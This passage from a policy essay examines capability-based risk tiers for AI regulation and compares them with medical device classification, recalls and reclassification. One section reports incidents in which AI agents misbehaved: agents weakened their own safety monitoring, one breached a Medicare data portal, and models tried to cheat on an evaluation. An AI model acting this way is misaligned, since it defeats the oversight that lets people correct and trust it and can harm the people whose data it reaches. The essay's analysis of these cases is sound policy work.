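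METR's own tests have limits too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, judge that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Their November update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models improve fastest on tasks whose results a computer can check, because developers can train them on such tasks by reinforcement learning. Those tasks are also the easiest to score, so a risk tier based on test scores would partly reflect what is easy to score.

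### How developers have placed their own models

Several developers already apply something like regulatory tiers to their own models. Their safety policies define capability thresholds and promise stronger safeguards for models that cross them. Decisions made under these policies are the closest thing to a trial of capability-based tiers.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it applied AI Safety Level 3 of its policy for the first time. Level 3 requires tighter security against theft of the model and stricter filters against misuse for weapons. The policy requires this level for a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it applied Level 3 as a precaution because it could not rule the risk out, although it had done so for every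 earlier model. Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, stayed at Level 2.

OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT Agent as having "High" biological capability without definitive evidence that the product had reached that level. The *International AI Safety Report*, as quoted in Machine Herald (2026), states that several developers added safeguards that year because testing "could not rule out the possibility" that their models would help novices develop biological weapons.

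These are case reports from interested parties. The companies write the thresholds, choose the tests, interpret the results and can revise the policy afterwards, as Anthropic did when it updated its threshold for automated AI research in 2026. Nobody knows how often a developer wrongly left a model at a lower level, because outsiders rarely see the evidence. A decision to raise a model's level is somewhat more credible than a decision to leave it unchanged, since raising it costs the company money, but the company also chooses what the higher level requires.

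### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

A more recent decision concerned how fast AI is improving AI. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out in detail. The company must "observe or expect" twice the normal pace, meaning as much progress in one year as two years would otherwise bring. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic's position changed quickly:

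| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Risk report | Not met, but with less confidence than before |
| 2 November | Amended share prospectus | "May imminently meet" it |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | Met |

Anthropic explained the last step by citing "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not what it had observed in current models. The last two entries are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's research as a whole.

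A rule that waits for benchmark scores will always come late, because the research behind a faster trend has already happened by the time the trend shows up in the scores. That is a good reason to count a developer's expectations, but outsiders cannot check an expectation the way they can check a test. Zinner points out that the filing does not identify the future models or state how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them.

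Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is an offer document for 825 million shares. Companies have legal reasons to disclose every serious risk in such a document, and investors may like to read about rapid progress. Either could have been a reason to declare the threshold met, whatever the evidence.

### What METR found

METR, an outside organisation, had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They studied internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing, interviewed about 15 employees, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

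The central estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The threshold of 2 lies inside that interval, so the company could be on either side of it. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

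Readers cannot check much of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators disclose that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the work but accepted free use of the company's models.

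METR also thought that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. The public version put it at less than a factor of 2, but METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied 1.97. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version also called it plausible that the company exceeded a factor of 2 overall. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

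The two organisations therefore largely agreed on the facts and disagreed mainly on how to describe a number just under 2. Under a tiered law, that description could decide whether the heavy duties apply, even though a company at 1.97 is no safer than one at 2.03. Cotra (2026) interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

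Cotra also shows why the threshold is hard to test with staff surveys. Progress comes from both better methods and more computing power. If each normally supplies half of it and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as researchers, and in Cotra's simple model the researchers' speed-up must be the square of the speed-up in methods, so they would have to work nine times as fast. If surveyed researchers reported working twice as fast, that would therefore suggest much less than a doubling of progress. An authority would have to settle such assumptions before it could apply the threshold.

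Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to several plans, including plans to keep records of critical AI development work and to use AI to monitor people and AI systems for suspicious behaviour. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Only a law or an agreement could require all its competitors to adopt those measures.

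### Risks that tests did not reveal

Some failures became known only after the developer had started using a system. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. A capability test could have shown that the agents were able to do such things, but not that they would do them during ordinary work.

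The July incident at Hugging Face began during a test. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the two OpenAI models involved were trying to cheat on the evaluation. The testers learned something important about the models from the incident rather than from the score.

Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. Anthropic disclosed in August that one of its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests, had had a gap for eleven months. The company then raised its rating of the risk that its models would help someone make known chemical or biological weapons, though only to "low". Its tests of the models' abilities may have been accurate throughout, since the mistake concerned the safeguards, which those tests do not measure.

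These cases don't show how often tests miss a risk, because OpenAI chose which incidents to publish and nobody has published a matching list of dangers that testing caught in time. They do support a duty to report incidents at every tier, since an authority that receives reports only about upper-tier models cannot discover that it put a model in too low a tier.

### Who would run the tests

A regulator that sorts models by capability must either test them or check the developers' tests. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July 2026, days before the Commission's powers to enforce the rules for model providers took effect, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Stan adds that refusing a request for information is grounds for a fine. This helps the unit get evidence, but its staff must still review it.

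As a rough guide to the effort, METR's work at Anthropic took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks, for one company and one kind of risk. If each of the unit's 36 staff spent 44 weeks a year only on assessments of that size, they could complete about 57. Epoch AI lists 12 developers above the EU threshold, and the EU's code of practice for model providers specifies four systemic risks. Covering all four at each developer would take 48 assessments a year, not counting tests of models below the threshold, where any dangerous models the law misses would be.

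Outside help is available, but experienced testers are few. METR provides technical assistance to the European AI Office and also receives access and free model use from the companies it assesses. The October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto the review's publication, although it removed nothing. A public authority could insist on better terms. The AI Office has also arranged a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk.

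### The case for sorting by tests anyway

Tests do separate models, often by wide margins. Understanding AI lists METR's time horizons for models since the first ChatGPT:

| Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |

The last figure is 1,440 times the first. A twofold error would not change the order of these five models, and a legal threshold such as ten minutes would have been easy to apply to them. The uplift trial also separated two Claude models that Anthropic released on the same day. Tests work much less well for models close to the threshold, as the dispute over 1.97 shows.

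A rule for doubtful cases can deal with some of that imprecision. The developers who moved models to a higher tier in 2025 could do so without knowing that the models were dangerous, as long as they could no longer rule it out. A law could adopt the same rule, much as American law puts a new kind of medical device in the top class unless someone shows that a lower one is enough.

In the worked example, a regulator could lower the passing score until the test caught 9 of the 10 dangerous models, but the test would then flag 36 harmless models instead of 9. Tiers with a baseline would cost 385, compared with 398 at the higher cut-off. The saving is small because strict duties on harmless models add costs, and it would grow if the harm were worse than the example assumes.

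A rule that puts a model in the top tier unless its developer can rule out danger becomes less selective as models improve. Once models score near the maximum on the tests, developers can rule out danger for hardly any frontier model, so nearly all of them end up in the top tier. That may be the right outcome for those models, and the tests are then useful for identifying which weaker models can safely carry lighter duties. The AI Act applies such a rule only above its compute threshold.

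## Disputes over the class of medical devices

No court has yet had to decide whether a provider chose the right class under the AI Act, but courts and regulators have faced the same problem with medical devices for decades. Some of these devices are software, and a German court had to decide what it means for an app to "provide" information.

### The classes in Europe and the United States

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 2021, sorts devices into four classes. American law has had three classes since 1976, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) administers them.

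| Class | Typical devices | What the maker must do before sale |
|---|---|---|
| EU class I | Wheelchairs, bandages | Declare that the device meets the law |
| EU class IIa | Hearing aids | Have a notified body check its quality system and a sample of its technical files |
| EU class IIb | Ventilators | The same, with a larger sample |
| EU class III | Heart valves, hip implants | Have a notified body examine the file of each device; usually run a clinical study |
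| US class I | Elastic bandages | Follow the general rules; usually submit nothing to the FDA |
| US class II | Infusion pumps | Also follow special rules for the type; usually get "510(k)" clearance |
| US class III | Pacemakers | Get premarket approval, usually with clinical trials |

A notified body is an independent organisation that checks higher-class products in the EU before sale. To get 510(k) clearance in the US, a maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. This usually does not require a clinical trial.

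Both laws combine risk tiers with baseline obligations for every class. In the EU, the same general safety and performance requirements apply to medical software of every class, according to COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), a position paper from a European trade association. A class I maker must still show that its device is safe and works, keep technical documentation and report serious incidents. It is exempt only from having an outside body check all this before sale. In the United States, makers of devices in every class must follow rules on manufacturing quality and labelling, and must report deaths and serious injuries.

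The baseline duties for medical devices are much stronger than the AI Act's for general-purpose models. If a device is put in too low a class, patients lose an independent check, but the maker still has safety duties.

The EU class of a medical device depends on its intended purpose, as it does for AI systems under the AI Act. Tietjen (2025), in *Unfair competition law consequences of inaccurate risk classification of medical devices*, cites the legal definition of intended purpose, which refers to the use that the maker describes on the label, in the instructions, in its advertising and in its clinical evaluation. A camera sold for holiday photographs is not a medical device, but it becomes one if the company sells it for examining moles.

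### The Hamburg skin app

Two companies in Germany, Dermanostic and OnlineDoctor, offer much the same service. A patient photographs a skin problem, fills in a questionnaire and later receives a diagnosis from a dermatologist. Dermanostic had self-certified its app as class I. OnlineDoctor asked the Hamburg courts to ban the app until it had a certificate for class IIa or higher.

A competitor can bring such a case because German unfair competition law lets companies enforce rules on market conduct. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the ban on selling wrongly certified devices is one of these rules. A company that skips the notified body saves time and money that its rivals have to spend.

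The dispute was about Rule 11 of the MDR's classification annex. Under Rule 11, software that provides information "used to take decisions with diagnosis or therapeutic purposes" belongs in class IIa. It belongs in class IIb if those decisions could lead to surgery or a serious deterioration in health, and in class III if they could lead to death or irreversible harm. All other software is in class I.

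The courts disagreed over the class of Dermanostic's app. In September 2023, the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg ruled against the maker of a skin-check app. This appears to be an earlier round of the same dispute, though fn.legal's *Rechtsprechungsreport Produktrecht* (2025), a digest of case law, does not name the parties. On 10 January 2024, the Regional Court decided that class I was sufficient for Dermanostic's app. On 20 June 2024, the higher court overturned that decision (case 3 U 3/24) and banned the app, as its purpose was then stated, until it was certified in at least class IIa.

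Dermanostic had argued that its app only passed on what patients sent, without analysing it. According to CMS's *OLG Hamburg zum Inverkehrbringen medizinischer Software*, the court replied that Rule 11 does not require software to produce the information itself. The dermatologists used what the app delivered for their diagnoses, and in most cases they had no other information. The app also chose questions based on the patient's earlier answers, so it influenced what the dermatologist learned. The court rejected the argument that software belongs in class IIa only if it makes treatment much riskier than a visit to the doctor.

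Critics focused on this last point. A&O Shearman's *Telemedicine software under scrutiny* argues that the court should have asked how much risk the app added, since a dermatologist who receives a poor photograph can request another. On the court's reading, any messaging software that forwards medical information for a diagnosis could fall into class IIa. The Spitzenverband Digitale Gesundheitsversorgung (2024), an association of digital health companies, pointed out that doctors routinely use paper questionnaires for the same purpose.

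The critics are probably right about the risk. DocCheck, a German medical news site, quotes a dermatologists' association on a 2023 consumer test in which a doctor working through Dermanostic mistook a melanoma for a harmless skin change. A notified body examining the app could hardly have prevented that mistake. But the class under Rule 11 does not depend on how much risk the software adds, so the fault seems to lie more in the rule than in the court's reading of it.

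### What happened to the app afterwards

DocCheck reported that Dermanostic's app remained available as a self-certified class I device for "improving patient management". According to Tietjen, the new version has a revised purpose and a fixed questionnaire instead of one that adapted to patients' answers.

On 23 January 2025, the higher court rejected a request to penalise the company for breaking the ban, because the two versions of the app differed significantly. It did not have to decide whether the new version was in the wrong class. By April 2025 Dermanostic had a class IIa certificate, and its *Medical Device* page now describes the app as class IIa.

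The company kept the app in class I for a time by rewording its purpose and changing one feature. This looks like strategic downgrading. The fixed questionnaire did reduce the app's influence on the diagnosis, but dermatologists presumably still relied on the photographs and answers the app sent, and that reliance had been the court's main reason for requiring class IIa.

OnlineDoctor's own app was also in class I. It had gone through the procedure in 2021 under the older EU directive, and a transition rule let such devices stay on the market while their makers sought the new certificate. Legislators later extended this period to the end of 2028 for devices like this one, subject to conditions. The two similar services therefore had different duties because of when OnlineDoctor's app had gone through the procedure.

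DocCheck suspects that OnlineDoctor used device law to hold back a competitor, since the two were bidding for a contract with a large health insurer. Even if that is true, competitors can help a regulator because they understand the product and have a reason to complain when its class is too low. But they will complain only when it helps their business, so a dangerous device with no rivals may escape attention.

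### The plan to move medical software back down

Under the old directive, most stand-alone medical software was in class I. Rule 11 changed that, because almost all medical software provides information used in medical decisions. COCIR (2017) objected early that the rule classifies software by how severe a harm could be, regardless of how likely it is. An app that might contribute to one death in ten million uses could be in class III, while an app that often causes minor harm could be in class IIa.

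The German digital industry association Bitkom makes a similar complaint about systematic up-classification in *Medical devices and in vitro diagnostics* (2026). According to *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR*, by the law firm Gleiss Lutz, class I now contains virtually no medical software.

On 16 December 2025, the European Commission proposed a new Rule 11 as part of a wider revision of the MDR. Al-Faruque (2026), in *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification*, reports that the Commission wants to avoid putting software in a high class when it has little effect on patients. The new rule would put software in class I by default, with exceptions that depend on how serious the patient's situation is and on whether the software "drives" clinical management, for instance by helping with a diagnosis, or "informs" it without prompting immediate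 action.

The Commission took these categories from an international framework that sets them out as a grid. Its policy officer Nada Alkhayat called it "very complicated to take a matrix and try to turn it into words". Turning the proposed words back into a grid gives this result:

| Patient's situation | Output could cause harm of that gravity | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
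|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

No cell in the table contains class I. One of the exceptions puts software for a disease or condition "in a non-serious situation" in class IIa, and when several parts of a rule apply, the highest class takes precedence. COCIR concludes that the proposal may leave no software in class I, even though it names class I as the starting point. Gleiss Lutz reads the proposal similarly.

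COCIR also warns that makers could stay in a lower class by choosing the word "inform" over "drive" in a device's stated intended purpose. Two programs that do the same thing could then be in different classes. For a language model, the difference could be as small as writing "you may wish to consider a scan" instead of "the next step is a scan".

COCIR's two objections are hard to reconcile. It worries that the choice of verb will decide whether software is in class I, but the choice cannot have that effect if no software can be in class I. On a literal reading, the choice matters only in critical situations, where it decides between IIb and IIa. Both classes require a notified body, although the checks and reports are less frequent in IIa. The verb would matter more if legislators allowed some software into class I again and kept the two terms.

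COCIR represents makers of medical imaging, radiotherapy, electromedical equipment and health software, who would save money if more of their products were in lower classes. It proposes putting all software for non-serious conditions in class I. In other cases, the class would depend on whether a health professional oversees the output. Software that lets patients check smartphone photographs for melanoma would be in class III without such oversight and in class IIa with it.

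COCIR argues that authorities can verify oversight by asking whether a doctor reviews the output and can overrule it. That is easier to check than the difference between two verbs. But COCIR's text still refers to how the maker intends people to use the output, so a company could move its software down two classes by declaring that a doctor will supervise. COCIR also counts a doctor as overseeing the software if they monitor its performance over time without confirming each result. Under the AI Act, however, human oversight does not by itself lower a system's class.

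The boundary between classes I and IIa also matters for the AI Act because, as Taylor Wessing notes, some class I devices may fall outside the Act's high-risk class. The Commission had wanted to exempt medical devices from most of the Act, but EU negotiators rejected this in May 2026. An AI device that moves from IIa to I could therefore lose duties under both the medical device rules and the AI Act, which gives manufacturers more reason to seek the lower class.

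Other parts of the proposal would reduce the cost of being in a higher class. Notified bodies would have to cut their fees by at least half for the smallest companies, and certificates would no longer expire after five years. These changes would help companies whose harmless software is in too high a class, even if the software is not reclassified.

The proposal is not yet law because the European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final version. By early December 2026, Parliament's public health committee had adopted its position. According to *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, a page from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the committee largely kept the Commission's text, with some changes.

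### A top class by default

Under American law, a new kind of device that is not substantially equivalent to anything on the market starts in class III, whatever its risk. Since 1997 its maker has been able to ask the FDA for a lower class through the De Novo procedure. The maker must show that the general rules, with special rules if needed, give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new category in class I or II, and later devices can claim substantial equivalence to the first one.

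In April 2018, the FDA used its De Novo pathway to put IDx-DR in class II. The software checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image. The company had tested it in a clinical study of several hundred patients, so the FDA had evidence about the product before it chose the class.

The American default gives a company with a new product a reason to produce evidence, since without it the product stays in the most expensive class. If the regulator has not thought of a danger, this default errs on the side of strictness, while the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses leaves the product out.

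But companies can avoid the default by arguing that their device is not really new. A maker compares its device with a predicate, whose maker had compared it with an earlier one, and so on, so small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose a regulator accepted any AI model that was no more than 20 percent more capable than a model it had already accepted. After five such steps, it could have accepted a model about two and a half times as capable as the first without examining any of them thoroughly.

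### Metal hips and surgical mesh

Metal-on-metal hip replacements, in which a metal ball moves in a metal socket, reached American patients through 510(k) clearance even though they were in class III. Designs of this type had been on sale before 1976, and the law let makers use 510(k) for such types until the FDA formally called for applications for full approval. Congress told the FDA in 1990 to deal with these leftover types, but the agency did not call for applications for metal-on-metal total hips until 2016.

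In the meantime, companies got new designs cleared by comparing them with older ones. DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, recalled its ASR hips in August 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide. Registry data from England and Wales showed that about one in eight patients needed another operation within five years. In some patients, metal debris from the joint had damaged the surrounding tissue.

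Surgical mesh, long used to repair hernias, was in class II when the FDA began clearing it in 2002 for repairing pelvic organ prolapse through the vagina. Some women suffered lasting pain, bleeding or mesh that wore through the surrounding tissue. In 2011 the FDA warned that serious complications were "not rare". It moved this use of mesh to class III in January 2016, and in April 2019 it ordered the remaining makers to stop selling the products because the companies had not shown that they were safe and effective enough. Mesh for hernias stayed in class II, so the class again depended more on the use than on the material.

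Regulators had put the hips in the right class but did not enforce its requirements, and had put the mesh in the wrong class for this use. The harm was similar because neither device's makers had to run the trials that full approval usually requires.

It is less certain that those trials would have prevented the harm, because a higher class helps only if its tests can find the danger in question. Many of the ASR hips failed only after several years, and a trial that followed a few hundred patients for two years might have missed the problem. DePuy also sold ASR hips in Europe, where a notified body had to check them before sale.

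### How far the comparison with AI goes

A regulator can learn a good deal about a hip implant or a skin app from its intended purpose, even a badly worded one. A general-purpose AI model has no comparable purpose. A patient can send a photograph of a rash to an ordinary chatbot, which may offer its own opinion on what the rash is, something Dermanostic's software never did. Yet if the chatbot's maker gives it no medical purpose, it is generally not a medical device, and the patient relies on software that no notified body has checked, with no dermatologist involved.

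Digitalzentrum Chemnitz, a German centre that advises companies on digital technology, recommends examining the impression an AI application makes on its users and what it can actually do. This approach might cover a chatbot that its maker presents as a doctor, but it would not cover general-purpose chatbots, which probably receive most health questions.

Device regulators have also been slow to correct a device's class. The FDA moved mesh for prolapse to class III fourteen years after first clearing it, and took forty years to enforce the class of metal-on-metal hips. Developers often replace an AI model within a year or two. If reclassifying a model took three years, most of its users would have switched to a successor before the stricter duties applied. Reclassifying individual models, as the European Commission can do by designating a model below the compute threshold, is therefore useful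 only if it happens within months.

Device law may offer a better example in how it handles updates. The FDA lets a maker agree in advance on a plan for software changes, and changes within the plan need no new review. Al-Faruque reports that the Commission's proposal would let notified bodies agree to such plans too. An AI regulator could use them for routine retraining and require a new assessment when a model gained abilities outside the plan. This approach assumes that developers can predict a model's new abilities, which is much harder for a general-purpose model than for software that reads retinal photographs.

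These disputes do not show how often regulators or makers choose the wrong class, because correctly classified devices rarely attract attention. The FDA clears roughly 3,000 devices a year through 510(k), and people remember the hip implants and the mesh because they injured so many patients. The Hamburg case became known because a competitor sued.

Errors that put a device in too high a class are even harder to see. After the Hamburg ruling, some small companies may have dropped harmless telemedicine apps because they could not afford an assessment by a notified body. No patient would have been injured and no competitor would have complained, so there would be no case to study.

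## Recalls and reclassifications of medical devices

American databases cover tens of thousands of devices, so they give broader evidence than single disputes of how often devices end up in the wrong class. Several medical teams have used them to study recalls and find out which devices go wrong after the FDA lets them onto the market. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) uses them to study what happened after the FDA moved whole types of device to a lower class. Some of the recall researchers want stricter checks before sale, while Rogers, an economist at Indiana University, concludes that the FDA could loosen its requirements for many older devices.

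### The 510(k) route

Nearly all the devices in the recall studies reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) process, which requires a new device to be substantially equivalent to an earlier device, called its predicate. The FDA treats the two as equivalent if they have the same intended use and sufficiently similar technology. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) explain in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* that makers often support the claim of equivalence with laboratory tests and written descriptions.

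The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database shows that the agency received the submission for Annalise Enterprise, software that flags urgent scans for radiologists, on 28 November 2025 and found it substantially equivalent to a predicate device 95 days later.

In a 2010 survey that Rogers cites, 204 mostly young companies reported average FDA-related costs of $24 million for a 510(k) device and $75 million for one that needed premarket approval. Dubin and colleagues counted 28,246 devices cleared through the cheaper 510(k) route between 2008 and 2017, and 310 that received premarket approval.

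Critics call the build-up of small changes along a chain of predicates "predicate creep". *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, lists other complaints, including the lack of a clear definition of "intended use".

In these studies, device classes and recall classes are numbered in opposite directions. A Class I device is the least risky kind, such as a tongue depressor, but a Class I recall is the most serious kind, which the FDA's *Recalls Background and Definitions* page defines as involving a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. A Class II recall usually concerns temporary or reversible harm, and Class III recalls are the mildest.

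### Devices with recalled predicates

A maker may use a device as a predicate even after a Class I recall. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) examined 156 devices with 510(k) clearance and a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates could be identified, 56 (44.1 percent) had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Because the predicates of the other 29 were not identified, the share among all 156 devices could be from 36 to 54 percent.

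The 44.1 percent figure is weak evidence of danger on its own, because it covers only devices that failed. If 44 percent of trouble-free devices also had recalled predicates, having a recalled predicate would make no difference to risk. Kadakia and colleagues therefore also compared the descendants of recalled predicates with matched controls. The descendants were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall (95 percent confidence interval, 3.6 to 11.4).

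In *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, Everhart and colleagues (2023) studied all the devices they could trace, not only those that failed. They used software to find the predicates of 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. By the end of 2020, 4,007 of these devices (11.4 percent) had a Class I or Class II recall. The probability of a recall was 9.3 percentage points higher for devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls than for devices whose predicates had none.

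That is a large difference, but it applies to only 0.8 percent of the devices, or about 280. Even if the predicates caused all of the extra risk, they would account for about 26 of the 4,007 recalled devices. A ban on predicates with several ongoing recalls would therefore prevent few recalls, though Kadakia and colleagues' results suggest that a wider ban might prevent some of the most serious ones.

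### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI-enabled devices, nearly all cleared through the 510(k) pathway. By November 2024, 60 of them (6.3 percent) had been recalled. These devices had 182 recall events, 109 of them for diagnostic or measurement errors.

The researchers found that 43.4 percent of the recall events came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all 510(k) devices. The difference may be smaller than it looks because many AI devices were new when the study ended. Any later recalls of those devices had not happened yet, which raises the share that came early. The researchers' estimate of the share of devices with a recall accounts for this, and is 3.4 percent after one year and 8.2 percent after five.

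Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after the researchers adjusted for medical field, company type and clearance period. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors push such companies to launch early. Another possible explanation is that big companies have more customers, who find more faults. The researchers relied on public summaries, so they may have missed tests that makers ran but didn't report. Makers can also fix software with updates that nobody labels as recalls.

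Lee and colleagues propose testing devices on new patients before sale, or letting clearances lapse unless the maker supplies further evidence. Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, told Healthcare Dive that the FDA might revoke a clearance after five years if no clinical data or proof of real-world performance had appeared.

### Why a recall does not prove that the class was wrong

Dubin and colleagues found that about 97 percent of recalled devices had come through the 510(k) pathway, but so had 99 percent of all the devices they studied. After allowing for time on the market, devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the recall risk of 510(k) devices and 7.3 times the risk of a Class I recall. Nine years after approval, an estimated 32 percent of them had been recalled, compared with about 13 percent of 510(k) devices.

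This is not evidence that clinical trials make devices dangerous, because the FDA puts devices in Class III for being risky and often watches them more closely after approval, so more of their faults come to light. Recall rates also vary by field for reasons unrelated to class. In the same study, 16.1 percent of radiology devices had a recall, compared with 2.6 percent of physical medicine devices. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 6.2 percent for plastic surgery devices.

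Recalled predicates raise the same difficulty. A device and its predicate do similar jobs and may come from the same maker, so both may fail because the job is hard or the company checks its products poorly. Matching controls for some of these factors, but probably not all.

Even if bad predicates do cause recalls, the remedy may be to choose better predicates, without reclassifying any devices. The FDA drafted guidance on choosing predicates in 2023 but had not finalised it when Healthcare Dive reported on the study of AI devices in 2025.

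To show that a device was in the wrong class, a researcher would have to know how it would have done in another class. Researchers also can't use recalls to identify harmless devices placed in too high a class (p in the worked example).

### What happened when the FDA lowered a class

Reclassifications come closer to showing how a device would have done in another class, because the same type of device is regulated first in a higher class and then in a lower one. Rogers examined 12 types that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, including daily-wear soft contact lenses. Extended-wear lenses stayed in Class III. For moves from Class II to Class I, Rogers used FDA actions in 1996 and 1998 that exempted selected types from the 510(k) requirement.

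The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose inventors file 8 patents a year for one type of device before a move and 25 after it, while filings for a similar type that did not move rise from 8 to 13. The first type gained 17 and the second gained 5, so the estimated effect of the move is the difference, 12 patents a year. This estimate is right only if both types would have followed the same trend without the move. Rogers found no sign of diverging trends in the decade before the moves, and repeated the calculation with three different comparison groups.

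When device types moved from Class III to Class II, patents rose by an estimated 11.6 a year relative to types with similar histories, from a base of about 8, or 140 percent. Submissions of new devices to the FDA rose by 3 a year from a base of about 1, or 315 percent. The companies with the least experience of FDA procedures increased their submissions by about 850 percent, and the most experienced by about 50 percent. This supports the worry, which Hacker raised about small AI developers, that heavy duties burden newcomers most.

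Rogers reports no significant change in serious adverse events after these moves. Hospitalisations, however, rose by about 3 a year per device type relative to types with similar histories, a statistically significant increase from a base of one every four years. The other two comparisons give nearly the same figure but are too imprecise to rule out no change. With only 12 device types, a lack of significance is weak evidence of safety.

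Some of the rise may reflect wider use, because a device that more patients use will injure more of them even if it is no more dangerous. Rogers could not check this for the moves from Class III to II, since only three of the 12 device types matched procedures in the insurance data.

Moving devices from Class II to Class I had smaller effects on invention but seemed to make the devices safer. Hospitalisations fell by 61 to 71 percent relative to the level Rogers would have expected without the move, and deaths probably fell as well. Outpatient procedures that used the devices became cheaper, by 32 percent according to the paper, but the estimate is on a logarithmic scale, where 0.32 corresponds to a fall of about 27 percent.

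### Lawsuits in place of review

Devices became safer when the FDA stopped reviewing them, and Rogers attributes the improvement to liability. In the 1990s, many American courts held that federal clearance of a device blocked injury claims under state law, a doctrine known as preemption. A maker that no longer needed clearance lost that defence. Injured patients could then sue it over a bad design, which gave it a stronger incentive to design its devices well.

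If that is right, the companies with the most to lose should have improved most. A small company can escape a large judgment through bankruptcy, so Shavell's point about injurers who cannot pay applies here. Rogers found that the largest third of listed companies became over 150 percent more likely to file a patent that mentioned safety. Smaller companies responded less, and their serious adverse events fell less.

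Another test came in 2015, when the FDA deregulated more than 200 further Class II device types. Most already had little protection from lawsuits, so their makers had no new liability to fear, and Rogers found no change in safety. Galasso and Luo, in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), also link lawsuits over devices to safer products, and to a temporary loss of innovation in the product categories involved.

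The timing complicates this explanation, however. In 1996 the Supreme Court weakened the defence for Class II devices in *Medtronic v. Lohr*, so a device type that the FDA deregulated in 1998 would have lost some of its protection even if it had stayed in Class II. The FDA's decision may still have mattered, because courts took years to work out what the ruling meant, but the two effects are hard to separate.

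### The problem with the injury reports

In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, Matthew Fiedler of the Brookings Institution points out a more basic problem in an earlier version of the study. The injury figures come from MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse events, which left out manufacturers' reports until 1996, just when many device types moved from Class II to Class I.

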